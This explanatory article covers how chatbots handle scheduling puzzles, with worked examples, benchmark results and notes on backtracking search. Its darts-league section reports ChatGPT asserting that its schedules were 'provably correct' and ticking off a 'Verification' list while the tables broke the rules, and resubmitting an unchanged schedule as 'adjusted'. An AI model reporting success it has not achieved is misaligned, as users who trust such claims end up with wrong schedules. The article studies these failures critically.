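# Chatbots and scheduling puzzles: how often they solve them, and how they report success when the answer is wrong

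## What a scheduling puzzle asks for, and how an answer is checked

Solving a scheduling puzzle means arranging people, tasks or matches without breaking any of a list of rules. Examples include a hospital rota, an exam timetable, a seating plan that mixes the guests at every course, and the fixture list of a darts league. Many people now give such puzzles to chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large collections of text to continue a text piece by piece. They can produce a neat table for almost any request, but the table may break some of the rules, and the chatbot may still say that it follows them all. A reader who only glances at the table will often miss the errors, because a wrong schedule can look much like a right one.

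### Constraints, valid schedules and objectives

Computer scientists treat a scheduling puzzle as a constraint satisfaction problem. It has variables, which are the things to decide; a set of allowed values for each variable; and constraints, which limit how values can be combined. In an exam timetable, the variables are the exams and the allowed values are the time slots. One constraint is that two exams can't share a slot if any student takes both.

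A hard constraint is a rule that a schedule must obey, such as "no student sits two exams at once". A request like "avoid Friday afternoons if possible" is only a preference. A schedule is valid if it is complete and breaks no hard constraint (research papers usually call this "feasible"). If no valid schedule exists, the puzzle is unsatisfiable, and the right answer is to say so.

Jain and Wetter (2025), in *R-ConstraintBench*, wrote out a standard example, the resource-constrained project scheduling problem. It has a list of tasks, each with a fixed duration, and a list of resources such as crews or forklifts, each with a limited capacity. The variables are the start times. If task B must wait for task A, then

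start(B) ≥ start(A) + duration(A)

and for every resource, at every moment t,

total demand of the tasks running at t ≤ capacity at t.

Further rules can close a resource for maintenance, give a task an earliest start or a deadline, or forbid two particular tasks from overlapping.

Many versions also have an objective, a quantity that a valid schedule should minimize or maximize. For a building project, it is often the time from the first start to the last finish. Jain and Wetter deliberately left out the objective so that each schedule was either right or wrong and they could trace every failure to a constraint.

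### Why finding a schedule can be harder than checking one

To check a project schedule, a person goes through the rules one at a time and compares the start times, so twice as many rules means roughly twice as much work. Finding a schedule can be harder because choices interfere with each other. If two jobs need the same forklift, for example, either may go first. Thirty such pairs allow 2³⁰ combinations of decisions, more than a billion, and a choice that looks harmless for the first pair may leave too little time before the deadline of the twentieth. The person searching then has to backtrack, which means undoing an earlier choice that led to a dead end and trying another.

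Some scheduling problems are easier to solve. Jain and Wetter point out that if the only rules are of the form "A before B" and they aren't circular, any order that follows them is a solution, and an algorithm can find one in time proportional to the number of tasks plus the number of rules. The problem becomes NP-complete when they add maintenance closures, time windows and pairs of tasks that may not overlap.

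NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether a project has a valid schedule is one such problem, since the schedule itself is the evidence. An NP-complete problem is among the hardest in NP because a fast procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years, and most researchers believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

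An everyday task like exam timetabling can be treated as a colouring problem. Each exam is a dot, a line joins two dots if some student sits both exams, and each time slot is a colour. The timetable is valid exactly when no line joins two dots of the same colour. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) uses this problem to test language models. An algorithm can always determine whether a valid colouring exists, but with three or more colours the problem is NP-complete.

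NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases in a family of puzzles become as the puzzles grow. It does not make any particular rota hard, and many large ones are easy. It also guarantees a quick check only when the answer is a valid schedule. A claim that no schedule exists usually has no short proof, because someone has to rule out every possibility, either one by one or with a general argument. A claim that a schedule is the shortest possible is hard to check for the same reason. A reader can confirm that a schedule is valid and takes twelve days without learning whether an eleven-day schedule exists.

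### Who searches and who checks

The simplest way to use a language model on such a puzzle is direct solving, in which the model writes the schedule itself without running code or calling another program. Much of the recent work concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. This working can include trial and error, backtracking, and a self-check, in which the model examines its own schedule.

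A solver is a program that searches systematically for a valid or best schedule. If it finishes without finding one, it has proved that none exists. An outside checker is a program or person that tests a finished schedule against every constraint, independently of the model. The checker does not need to be able to solve the puzzle.

Jain and Wetter first used a solver to discard every randomly generated puzzle for which it found no valid schedule, so that a model could not fail merely because the puzzle was impossible. After the model answered, a separate program checked task order, resource use, time windows and forbidden overlaps, and recorded which kinds of rule the schedule broke. A model's validity rate (called "feasibility rate" in most papers) is the share of puzzles for which it returns a valid schedule.

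This kind of marking gives no partial credit because a single broken constraint spoils an otherwise plausible answer (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026). The checker for *MathConstraint*, their set of 39 types of combinatorial puzzle, fixes the submitted arrangement in place and has a solver test whether the constraints can still hold. It doesn't compare the model's answer with a stored one, since a puzzle may have thousands of correct answers.

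### Nine people, four days

The social golfer problem, one of the puzzles in *MathConstraint*, is to schedule players into equal groups each week so that no two players share a group more than once. Miller, Valkov and Abel (2025), in *Combinatorial solutions to the Social Golfer Problem*, trace it to a question posted to an internet newsgroup in 1998, about 32 golfers who play in fours. They came to the problem while sorting people into breakout rooms for online meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the reference site MathWorld, organisers of bowling, golf, bridge and tennis events often take on such problems "unaware of the problem complexity".

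In a small example, nine people meet in three groups of three on each of four days, and every pair must meet exactly once. Nine people make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. Each group contains three pairs, so the three groups cover nine pairs a day. Four days cover exactly 36, so if one pair meets twice, some other pair never meets. Here is a solution, with the people numbered 1 to 9.

| Day | Groups | Pairs that meet |
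|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 456 789 | 1-2, 1-3, 2-3, 4-5, 4-6, 5-6, 7-8, 7-9, 8-9 |
| 2 | 147 258 369 | 1-4, 1-7, 4-7, 2-5, 2-8, 5-8, 3-6, 3-9, 6-9 |
| 3 | 159 267 348 | 1-5, 1-9, 5-9, 2-6, 2-7, 6-7, 3-4, 3-8, 4-8 |
| 4 | 168 249 357 | 1-6, 1-8, 6-8, 2-4, 2-9, 4-9, 3-5, 3-7, 5-7 |

The pattern is easier to see with the numbers in a square, 123 above 456 above 789. The rows give day 1 and the columns give day 2. The diagonals sloping down to the right, wrapping round at the edge, give day 3, and those sloping down to the left give day 4.

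Without the trick, there are about 6.1 billion schedules to search, since nine people can split into three groups of three in 280 ways and four days allow 280⁴ combinations. After any first day, only 36 of the 280 splits avoid a repeated pair on day 2. Two splits then remain for day 3, and one for day 4. That gives 280 × 36 × 2 × 1 = 20,160 valid schedules, about one in 305,000. A fifth day without a repeated pair is impossible because each person meets two others a day and there are only eight others to meet. Miller and colleagues give the general limit for n people in groups of s as (n − 1)/(s − 1) rounds, rounded down.

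Now swap 8 and 9 on day 4, so that it reads 169 248 357.

The line looks as valid as the one it replaces, with three groups of three and everyone from 1 to 9 appearing once. The same is true of the other three days, so a reader who checks the schedule one day at a time finds no fault. Checking totals does not help either, because the four days still produce 36 meetings and each person still has eight. The fault appears only when somebody tallies the pairs by name across all four days. The single swap has made eight of the 36 pairs wrong, since 1-9, 6-9, 2-8 and 4-8 now meet twice, and 1-8, 6-8, 2-9 and 4-9 never meet.

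The tally takes a couple of minutes by hand, and the work grows slowly with the size of the puzzle. For the 32 golfers of the original question, the limit is ten weeks. Checking a ten-week schedule means listing 480 pairs and looking for repeats, which takes an evening. Finding one is much harder, because there are about 59 billion billion ways to arrange a single week. According to Miller and colleagues, Shen had constructed a design that fits the case and Colbourn solved it independently in 1999, but it was 2004 before Aguado recognised that the design answered the golfers' question and published a schedule.

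### A darts league

DaveC426913, a member of Physics Forums, posted a transcript that shows what this looks like from the user's side in the thread *How far will we let AI control us?*. It is only an anecdote. The transcript does not name the version of ChatGPT, and the user posted it because the exchange had gone wrong. But it is complete, and anyone can check the tables.

The user asked for a schedule for ten darts teams on five boards, in which every team plays every other team once and changes boards as the weeks go by. ChatGPT's first reply correctly stated that no team could have a new board every week, because there are nine weeks and only five boards. It said that instead no team would play on the same board in consecutive weeks, but its table had team A on board 1 all season. When the user pointed this out, the second reply agreed and introduced a rule that moved every match along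 by one board each week. Its table was worse, with team C on two boards at once in week 3. The third reply offered a "provably correct" answer, and its pairings were correct, with each of the 45 matches appearing once. It then applied the one-board shift again, stated that "No logical contradictions are possible", and ended with a list headed "Verification", in which one of the ticked items was that no team played on the same board in consecutive weeks.

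Team I is on board 2 in both week 1 and week 2. Teams H, G and F also stay on the same boards, and the whole printed table has twenty such repeats. Team I repeats because it moves up from the second match to the first in the list of pairings, and the shift of one board puts it back on board 2. No team moves more than one place in the list from one week to the next, so a shift of two boards a week would have met the rule with the same pairings.

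The same user had posted an earlier attempt, from around the start of May 2025, in julian's thread *ChatGPT has started talking to me!*. In that schedule, team 1 was on board 1 for all ten nights. When the user objected, ChatGPT agreed, restated the requirement, and gave an "adjusted" schedule that was identical to the first. The user complained only about the boards, but teams 5 and 10 also never meet, and neither do teams 8 and 9. Nobody in the transcript mentions this, although ChatGPT claimed in both replies that every team plays every other exactly once. The repeated board numbers in team 1's column are easy to see, but finding the missing pairs would have required a tally.

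Two conversations with one user give concrete examples of three failures, but they cannot show how common these failures are or whether current models still make them.

A false success report is a statement that a schedule meets the constraints when it does not. DaveC426913 considered calling it a lie and settled on "hallucination". The term "false success report" does not specify the cause, since a chatbot could tick off the constraints after a faulty check or without checking at all.

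Another is a search that stops partway. In the May 2025 thread, a second user, erobz, asked ChatGPT to schedule a similar tournament and reported getting only a partial schedule, with a statement of confidence that a full one existed and an offer to continue.

The last is to offer the rejected answer again, either by giving the identical table a new description or, as with the one-board shift, by reusing a rule that had already failed.

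## How often models produce a valid schedule, and which rules they break

Researchers measure how common these failures are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of puzzles with automatic marking. Three recent benchmarks test direct solving on scheduling puzzles, and their validity rates range from zero to 100%. The rate depends heavily on the kind of puzzle and on how much working a model can write before it answers, so it means little unless both are given.

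### Six families of puzzle

In *SCHEDBench* (August 2026), the most recent of the three papers, Sharma and Sharma used fixed templates to turn 1,132 puzzles into English. The puzzles came from collections that scheduling researchers already used, some of them decades old. Two people compared a sample of 100 with the originals and found no errors of meaning. An outside checker then marked each model's answer.

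More than half of the puzzles are project schedules of the kind that Jain and Wetter used, with durations, shared resources and tasks that must wait for others. A single-mode project gives each task one duration and one set of demands. In a multi-mode project, the model has to choose between several versions of each task, such as a quick one that needs more workers. In a job-shop puzzle, each job is a fixed sequence of steps that each need a particular machine for a given time. The rest are nurse rosters and university timetables.

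Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba tried every puzzle once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with a validity rate of 55.9%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 29.5%. The average was 15.2%, but few models or model families scored close to it.

| Family | Puzzles | Easy, average of 13 models | Medium | Hard | GPT-5.5, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop | 262 | 14.4% | 14.7% | 14.5% | 98.1% |
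| Project, single-mode | 400 | 10.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 22.0% |
| Project, multi-mode | 300 | 33.0% | 13.6% | 5.8% | 56.7% |
| Nurse roster, 28 days | 69 | 97.0% | 62.4% | 1.7% | 63.8% |
| Nurse roster, 7 days | 80 | 27.9% | 31.1% | 28.7% | 91.2% |
| University timetable | 21 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

GPT-5.5 returned a valid schedule for 257 of the 262 job-shop puzzles, while seven of the other models solved none. But GPT-5.5 solved only 4% of the largest single-mode projects. On the timetables, all thirteen models together produced three valid answers in 273 attempts.

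Nine of the thirteen models, including both GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Llama 3.3, solved exactly 12 of the 18 medium 28-day nurse rosters. This suggests that the outcome depends more on some feature of the individual rosters than on the model's skill. The 28-day rosters also account for most of the valid schedules the weakest models produced. GPT-5.4, which came last, produced 42 valid schedules, and 39 of them were 28-day rosters.

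### How much working the models wrote

GPT-5.4's last place is surprising, since it is a large model and only one version older than the winner, GPT-5.5. The likely reason is its default "reasoning effort", a setting developers can change to control how much working a model writes before its reply. Sharma and Sharma left the models on their default settings, to match what a developer would get without changing them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4*, a documentation page for developers, lists that model's default as "none", while OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists the newer model's as "medium".

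A model without hidden reasoning can still write its steps into the reply, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends asking for this when the effort is "none". Sharma and Sharma's instructions ruled this out by allowing only the schedule in the reply, so GPT-5.4 could not revise a start time once it had written it. Its 3.7% is therefore its score when it writes a schedule without working through the puzzle first. In a smaller test where it could write a program to find the schedule, it solved all 100 job-shop puzzles, so it could evidently read them.

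The difference between 3.7% and 55.9% could therefore come from the model version, the amount of working, or both. Sharma and Sharma acknowledge that longer reasoning might change their results and leave the question to later work. They don't report how much working each of the other models wrote, so their ranking compares default settings as much as models. A test of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol could not have the same problem, because OpenAI sets that model to "medium" by default and does not offer "none".

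### Puzzles that need no search

Sharma and Sharma print one job-shop puzzle in full. Ten film scenes each have five steps, every step needs one of five crew stations for a stated number of hours, and a station can handle only one step at a time. There is no deadline, but the model has to keep each scene's steps in order and make the overall schedule as short as possible.

Without a deadline, finding a valid schedule takes no search. A person can schedule the first scene's five steps one after another, then the second scene's, and so on, so that no two steps overlap. This schedule takes 2,507 hours, more than four times as long as the best known schedule of 590 hours, but it breaks no hard constraint and the checker would accept it.

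Running tasks one at a time also works for the single-mode projects, which Sharma and Sharma define by durations, resource capacities and an order between tasks. If any valid schedule exists, each task must fit within the capacities on its own, so running the tasks singly can't overload anything. Together the two families make up 662 of the 1,132 puzzles. Finding a valid schedule for these puzzles doesn't require a search, so a model that returns an invalid one has made a bookkeeping error. It may have lost track of a duration or let two steps overlap while trying to save time.

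The job-shop results fit this reading. Their "easy" and "hard" labels describe how difficult it is for a solver to find the shortest schedule and prove it is the shortest, not how difficult it is to find a valid one. The average validity rate is almost the same at all three levels. For the projects, the labels follow the number of tasks, and the validity rate falls steeply as that number grows.

Unlike single-mode projects, multi-mode projects draw some resources from a fixed stock that can run out. A bad choice of versions can use up the stock no matter how slowly the work proceeds, so finding a valid combination may require a search. On puzzles with 32 activities, a size found in both families, the average validity rate was 10.9% for single-mode projects and 5.8% for multi-mode ones. The models did better on multi-mode projects overall, but those puzzles are generally smaller.

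Valid schedules can also be very poor. Half of GPT-5.5's valid schedules were within 10.5% of the best known result, but the average excess was 741%, so a minority must have been far worse. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have run everything one at a time, but the published figures can't confirm this, because Sharma and Sharma pool the results for all the problem families, and nurse rosters can produce huge excesses too. Llama 3.3, whose valid schedules were mostly rosters, had an average excess of 1,202%.

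A smaller benchmark, *NL⇒ Schedule* (Liao, Du and colleagues, 2026), shows more precisely where the bookkeeping errors occur. It has 240 scheduling problems about cooking, construction, manufacturing and pharmaceuticals, written as ordinary paragraphs. Each problem has five to ten tasks that compete for the same machines, again without deadlines, so the slow schedule is always available. The nine models tested were from 2025 or earlier. On five-task problems, the best models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each produced a valid schedule 32.5% of the time. On ten-task problems, the best rate was 17.5%.

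Many of these schedules were wrong regardless of their timing. Alibaba's Qwen3 left out whole tasks in 78.7% of its schedules. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually included all the tasks but often dropped steps or put them on the wrong machine. When Liao and colleagues had a language model read the problem and a solver do the scheduling, no combination got past 40%, which again suggests that reading the problem is the weak step. However, GPT-4 had polished the problem descriptions, so the text itself may have caused some of the difficulty.

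### What deadlines change

Jain and Wetter's puzzles do have deadlines. They print one puzzle along with a model's failed answer, and it is small enough to check by hand. It has eight tasks, and its rules about resources, order and forbidden overlaps together allow only two pairs of tasks to run at the same time, 2 with 6 and 3 with 5.

| Task | Length | Main limits | Model's answer | A valid schedule |
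|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | after 3, not before time 10 | 12–14 | 12–14 |
| 2 | 5 | after 5, not before time 6 | 14–19 | 14–19 |
| 3 | 7 | not before time 5, done by 16 | 5–12 | 5–12 |
| 4 | 6 | after 1 and 2, done by 27 | 19–25 | 20–26 |
| 5 | 3 | none | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| 6 | 6 | after 3, done by 20 | 12–18 | 14–20 |
| 7 | 8 | after 1 and 5, not before time 9 | 14–22 | 28–36 |
| 8 | 2 | after 1, 4 and 5 | 25–27 | 26–28 |

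Running the tasks one at a time fails here. Task 3 can't end before time 12. Task 2 can't run before task 3, because a maintenance closure delays task 2 until time 9 and task 3 would then miss its deadline. So tasks 1, 2, 4 and 6 all come after time 12. They take 19 units of time in total, so the last one can't end before time 31. That last task has to be either task 4, due by 27, or task 6, due by 20, and either would be late. The only way to meet every deadline is to run tasks 2 and 6 together, as the valid schedule does.

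The model did overlap tasks 2 and 6, but it also broke the rules by running task 6 alongside task 1, and task 7 alongside tasks 2, 4 and 6. It then listed a resource for task 6 that the puzzle never assigned to that task. The checker treated the assignment as valid and reported a clash with task 2 at four moments, so half of the eight lines in the error report come from this invented detail.

The prompt asked for the shortest schedule, although Jain and Wetter score only validity. This may have made the model less likely to produce a valid schedule. Its answer ends at time 27, but no valid schedule can end before 36, because tasks 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8 must all follow task 3, take 24 units in total and cannot overlap one another.

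### Adding constraints one at a time

The full R-ConstraintBench has 200 levels with ten puzzles each, and level k has exactly k rules of the form "A before B". Jain and Wetter first tested models on these puzzles with no other rules. Then they added closures, time windows and forbidden overlaps, each with a probability of 75%. Finally they turned the puzzles into a story about moving server racks from one data centre to another. They tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier.

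Jain and Wetter report a breakpoint for each model, the lowest level at which it solves fewer than seven of the ten puzzles. With order rules alone, GPT-5, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 never reached one. With the added constraints, o4-mini reached its breakpoint at level 25, Grok 4 at 40 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50, while GPT-5 and o3 still did not reach one by the highest level. They conclude that models have more trouble with the interaction of different kinds of constraint than with long chains of dependent tasks.

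Ten puzzles per level make the breakpoint a noisy measure. Suppose a model solves 90% of puzzles at every level. By luck alone it will solve six or fewer at about one level in 78, so it will more likely than not "break" before level 60, unless someone smooths the rates first. Jain and Wetter's weighted score is steadier:

score = (1 × F(1) + 2 × F(2) + … + 200 × F(200)) / (1 + 2 + … + 200)

F(k) is the validity rate at level k. Higher levels get more weight, and the upper half gets three quarters of the total.

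| Model | Score, abstract puzzles with all constraints | Score, data-centre move | Most frequent violation, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.924 | 0.661 | order of tasks (68.4%) |
| o3 | 0.931 | 0.214 | order of tasks (93.7%) |
| Grok 4 | 0.183 | 0.483 | forbidden overlap (48.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.289 | 0.282 | forbidden overlap (45.4%) |
| o4-mini | 0.259 | 0.028 | order of tasks (70.7%) |

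The other four models scored below 0.03 on both. The score of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 0.931 to 0.214. (The paper's list of models has o3-pro, but its tables have o3.) A model would score 0.931 if it solved everything up to level 193 and nothing after it, and 0.214 if it solved everything up to level 92 and nothing after it.

Jain and Wetter attribute the change to the way constraints combine in a realistic setting, and warn that success on abstract puzzles may not carry over. But the sample puzzles suggest a simpler explanation, that the story also changed the mix of constraints. Each rack has to go through five steps in a fixed order, and the level number doesn't count those rules. The level-1 sample has nine order rules where an abstract puzzle would have one. The data-centre sample also has fewer forbidden overlaps, covering only 5 of its 45 pairs of tasks, compared with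 49 of 66 in the abstract sample.

The table fits this explanation, since the models that mostly got the order wrong all did worse, while the two that mostly broke overlap rules held steady or improved. Most of o3's invalid schedules came from the data-centre puzzles, so its 93.7% mostly reflects errors on those puzzles. Two printed samples are too few to settle the matter, but they give reason to doubt that the story alone caused o3's failures.

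### The same constraints in a different order

SCHEDBench tests the effect of wording more cleanly, because Sharma and Sharma wrote 470 of the puzzles in several versions with the same content. One version was plain, one shuffled the order of the constraints, one changed only the theme and names, and one changed only the phrasing. For each puzzle, they counted the broken constraints per assignment (such as a start time or one nurse's shift) and measured how much that number changed between versions, in either direction.

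To measure how much the results varied between shuffles, the researchers shuffled each of 150 puzzles in three different ways and compared the shuffled versions with one another. For five models, going from the plain order to a shuffled one made more difference than going from one shuffle to another: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4. The effect was largest for Maverick, with a typical change of about 12 broken constraints per 100 assignments, against 7 or 8 between shuffles. For Haiku, the change was only slightly larger than the variation between shuffles. New themes had no effect beyond this kind of variation, and new phrasing had one only for Maverick.

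The threshold is higher than it looks because the "noise" also comes from reorderings, so a model that reacted strongly to every change of order would not exceed it. Some of the noise may also be random variation between runs. Sharma and Sharma set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. But according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the company's reasoning models generally do not accept that setting. Such randomness would affect both sides of the comparison, so it does not explain the result for the five models.

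The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Reordering a rota's rules may well produce a different schedule, but there is no reason to expect a better one.

When Sharma and Sharma changed the order, names and phrasing together, GPT-5.5's validity rate on the 470 puzzles dropped from 84.0% to 61.5%. On single-mode projects it dropped from 82% to 20%. The model's typical change was still zero in every one of these tests, because it is a median, which stays at zero as long as more than half of the puzzles are unaffected, even if the rest show a large loss. It is unclear why the combination did so much damage. The new names may have contributed, since the bigger projects reuse a limited stock of names with added modifiers, and similar names are easy to mix up.

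### Which rules the models break

In *ConstraintBench* (February 2026), Tso, Schmittou and colleagues let their models reason at much greater length. OpenAI's models, set to high effort, and Anthropic's models could each use up to 55,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning. The benchmark has 200 tasks in ten areas of business planning. A language model wrote the scenarios, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, confirmed that each had a valid answer and found the best one.

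GPT-5.2-pro gave the most valid answers, solving 65.0% of all tasks, two tasks more than GPT-5.2. Only four of the ten areas tested involve scheduling; the others include investment portfolios and warehouse locations. The six models averaged 76.7% on job-shop puzzles and 70.8% on staff shifts, but 8.3% on project planning and 0.8% on crew assignment, which asks how many hours each worker should spend on each task. GPT-5.2 did best on these four areas, with 38 valid schedules out of 80. Each area has only 20 tasks, so when one model's rate in an area is near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 points.

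Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of these job-shop puzzles but none of SCHEDBench's 262 on default settings. Extra reasoning may not fully explain the gap, because the puzzles also differ. Extra reasoning also has a drawback, since 13 of that model's 200 attempts ended without a usable answer. Valid answers were on average between 89% and 96% as good as Gurobi's, depending on the model. These figures come from the checker's own calculations, and the models sometimes misstated the cost or profit of their plans.

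Tso and colleagues sorted all 4,314 violations in the invalid answers.

| What went wrong | Where | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the structure of the problem | project planning (1,412), crew assignment (1,346) | 2,758 |
| Referred to things that do not exist | bin packing | 691 |
| Broke particular rules, such as delivery times or rest between shifts | vehicle routes, portfolios, staff shifts | 615 |
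| Overshot a budget or missed a minimum quantity | warehouse locations, order fulfilment | 105 |
| Other | various | 145 |

These are counts of broken constraints, and one mistake can break many. The six models made 110 failed attempts at project planning, averaging about 13 violations each. Most of the violations carry the same message, "duration too short", which appears for every model on nearly every task. Tso and colleagues interpret this as a systematic misreading by the models.

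The errors may instead come from the problem statement. In project planning, the model has to give both a start period and a finish period for each task. If a three-week task starts in week 4, many people would say it finishes in week 6, since it occupies weeks 4, 5 and 6. A checker that subtracts 4 from 6 gets two weeks and reports that the duration is too short. A model that counted the weeks inclusively would therefore break the duration rule on every task. The same models did well on the job-shop puzzles, where durations matter just as much but the model gives only start times, so this confusion can't arise.

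This is only a guess, because the one prompt that the paper prints is about warehouse locations. GPT-5.2 also solved a quarter of the project tasks, so the task statement can't have been impossible to understand. But six models from three companies are unlikely to all have trouble with durations in one area and not in another. Gurobi's proof doesn't show that the English statement was clear, because the solver was given a formal version of the task. The bin-packing errors might have a similar cause. Models referred to a bin called "b2-1", which looks like an attempt to name the first of several bins of type b2.

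Crew assignment is harder to explain this way. It has 38 kinds of violation, including tasks with too few hours and unbalanced workloads. The six models found one valid answer in 120 attempts.

Tso and colleagues work for a company called Haladir and describe their puzzle generator as a possible training environment for AI models. Jain and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells training data. Both companies have something to gain from tests on which current models do badly. This is a reason to look closely at the tasks, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

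### Other benchmarks and newer models

Some other benchmarks test related problems, but scheduling shared machines and limited crews is at most a part of each. Sharma and Sharma list NATURAL PLAN, which is about planning trips, meetings and calendars, and ZebraLogic, whose puzzles ask for an arrangement that fits every clue. *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) hides the timing constraints in conversations and reports that even the strongest models of the time could struggle with them. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 types of problem and does not let the model write code or call a solver.

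The scores in this section are already becoming outdated. The newest model in any of the three main benchmarks is an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, and none of them includes GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In July 2026, the leaderboard for Jain and Wetter's puzzles, Labelbox's *ConstraintBench* (2025), still listed its last update as 21 August 2025.

### How small error rates add up

A schedule has to satisfy every constraint at once, so a model can handle nearly all of them correctly and still fail most of the time. If it satisfies each constraint with probability p, and the n constraints are independent of one another, the chance of a valid schedule is pⁿ. With 99% per constraint and 100 constraints,

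0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 37% of the schedules are valid. SCHEDBench's single-mode projects have 322 constraints on average, and at that length the same 99% leaves about 4%. To get 95% of schedules right with 100 constraints, a model could afford only one error in about 2,000.

The formula is useful as a warning, but it does not fit the data well, because even one model's error rate per constraint varies widely between types of puzzle. GPT-5.5 solved 98.1% of the job-shop puzzles, which have 696 constraints on average. That implies roughly one error in 36,000 constraints. It solved only 22.0% of the single-mode projects, which implies about one error in 210.

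One reason is that errors cluster. In the eight-task puzzle, putting task 7 in the wrong place broke three overlap rules, and a model that gets durations wrong may break a rule on every task. For the same number of errors, clustering leaves more schedules valid. Suppose again that a model breaks 1% of all constraints, in puzzles with 100 constraints each. If every schedule contains one error, none is valid, but if all the errors fall in one schedule out of a hundred, 99% are valid.

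Tight deadlines also make the last few constraints harder to satisfy than the first, because moving a task to fix one violation can cause another. Constraints are easier to satisfy in a loose puzzle, where many of them hold almost wherever the tasks go. A reasoning model can also notice a broken constraint in its working and repair it before it answers, which the formula doesn't account for.

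## How a model searches for a schedule, and where it stops early

When a model repairs its own working in this way, it is doing a small search. Computer programs have a standard method for this, called backtracking, and the models can be compared with it.

### Backtracking on day three

In the nine-person puzzle, with day 1 fixed as 123 456 789 and day 2 as 147 258 369, a program has to split the nine people into three groups for day 3 so that nobody meets anyone a second time. It starts with the lowest-numbered person who has no group yet and tries partners in numerical order, skipping anyone that person has already met.

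| Step | Choice | Who can join them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with 5 | only 9 | group 159 |
| 2 | 2 with 4 | only 9, who already has a group | dead end, undo |
| 3 | 2 with 6 | only 7 | group 267 |
| 4 | 3 with 4 | only 8 | group 348, day complete |

At step 2, person 2 has already met 1, 3, 5 and 8, and person 4 has met 1, 5, 6 and 7. The only person new to both is 9, who is already in the group with 1 and 5. The program therefore takes 4 out, which returns it to its position after step 1, and tries the next partner for 2. Six people had no group at that point, and they can split into two threes in ten ways. Four of those ways put 2 and 4 together, so by undoing one choice the program rules out all four without writing any of them down.

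Many dead ends don't appear as immediately as this one. In Jain and Wetter's eight-task project, suppose a search starts task 2 only when task 6 has finished, at time 20. This breaks no constraint yet, but task 2 then ends at 25 at the earliest. Task 4 has to follow task 2 and takes 6 units, so it can't finish before 31, and its deadline is 27. When the search reaches task 4 and finds this conflict, it has to go back and change the start time of task 2.

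If every option for a choice fails, the program goes back one choice further. It keeps a record of what it has tried, so it never explores the same combination twice. If it runs out of options for the first choice, it has proved that the puzzle has no solution.

### Searching in writing

A language model has no undo of this kind, because it can only add tokens to the end of its text. Suppose it is writing day 3 and has produced "159 24". The second group needs a third person, but every number the model could add breaks a rule, and it can't delete the 4. If the reply may contain only the schedule, as in Sharma and Sharma's test, the model has to continue from a line that is already wrong.

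A model could avoid the trap by working out more than it writes. Each token takes a lot of computation, some of which might rule out the 4 in advance. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) gives some idea of how much models can work out this way on small puzzles, in which five items must each take a different one of five values. When Hou and Tang made their models answer at once, without written reasoning, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. Some of that drop may have other causes, because they also limited the answer to 48 tokens and supplied its opening.

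A reasoning model can write out its backtracking. *LR2Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, working on a 4×4 Sudoku. The top left cell could hold a 2 or a 4. The model assumed 2, found that the row would then need a 4 in a column that already had one, and changed the cell to 4. This is the same move as step 2 in the table.

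But when a model "goes back", it writes a new line below the old one. The rejected attempt stays in the text, and the model has to keep track of which lines still count. Nothing makes it try the remaining options in order or stops it from trying one twice. Each attempt also uses some of a limited supply of tokens. The written working may leave out part of what produced the answer, so it is only partial evidence of how the model searched.

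### What the working shows

Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models on 850 puzzles of six kinds: crosswords, acrostics, logic puzzles, cryptograms, Sudokus, and drop quotes, in which the solver places each column's letters in the right rows to reveal a quotation. None of these is a scheduling puzzle, but the logic puzzles come closest, since they give a list of clues and ask, for example, which runner finished at which time and bought which bread. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, solving an average of 23.6% of puzzles completely, and DeepSeek-R1 came second with 20.0%.

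The models solved far fewer of the larger puzzles. o1-preview solved 92% of the smallest logic puzzles but only 10% of the largest. Both o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 solved every 4×4 Sudoku but none of the 9×9 ones.

The models' working shows some of the reasons they fail. Models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4o, made deductions from single clues and did not go back to check them against the others. Other attempts reached a contradiction and kept returning to it without resolving it. In one logic puzzle, QwQ-32B narrowed a man's anniversary to two dates and went back and forth between them. It eventually wrote that both were impossible and that it would conclude with the best answer it had. If both options fail in a puzzle that has a solution, an earlier step must be wrong, and a backtracking program would have gone back to revise it.

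Chen and colleagues also measured how much the models repeated themselves, leaving out Sudoku, where repetition is normal. Models that repeated themselves more tended to finish fewer answers, because the loops used up the space. QwQ-32B also finished few answers, but it repeated itself less than other models with low completion rates and instead kept trying new things without reaching a conclusion.

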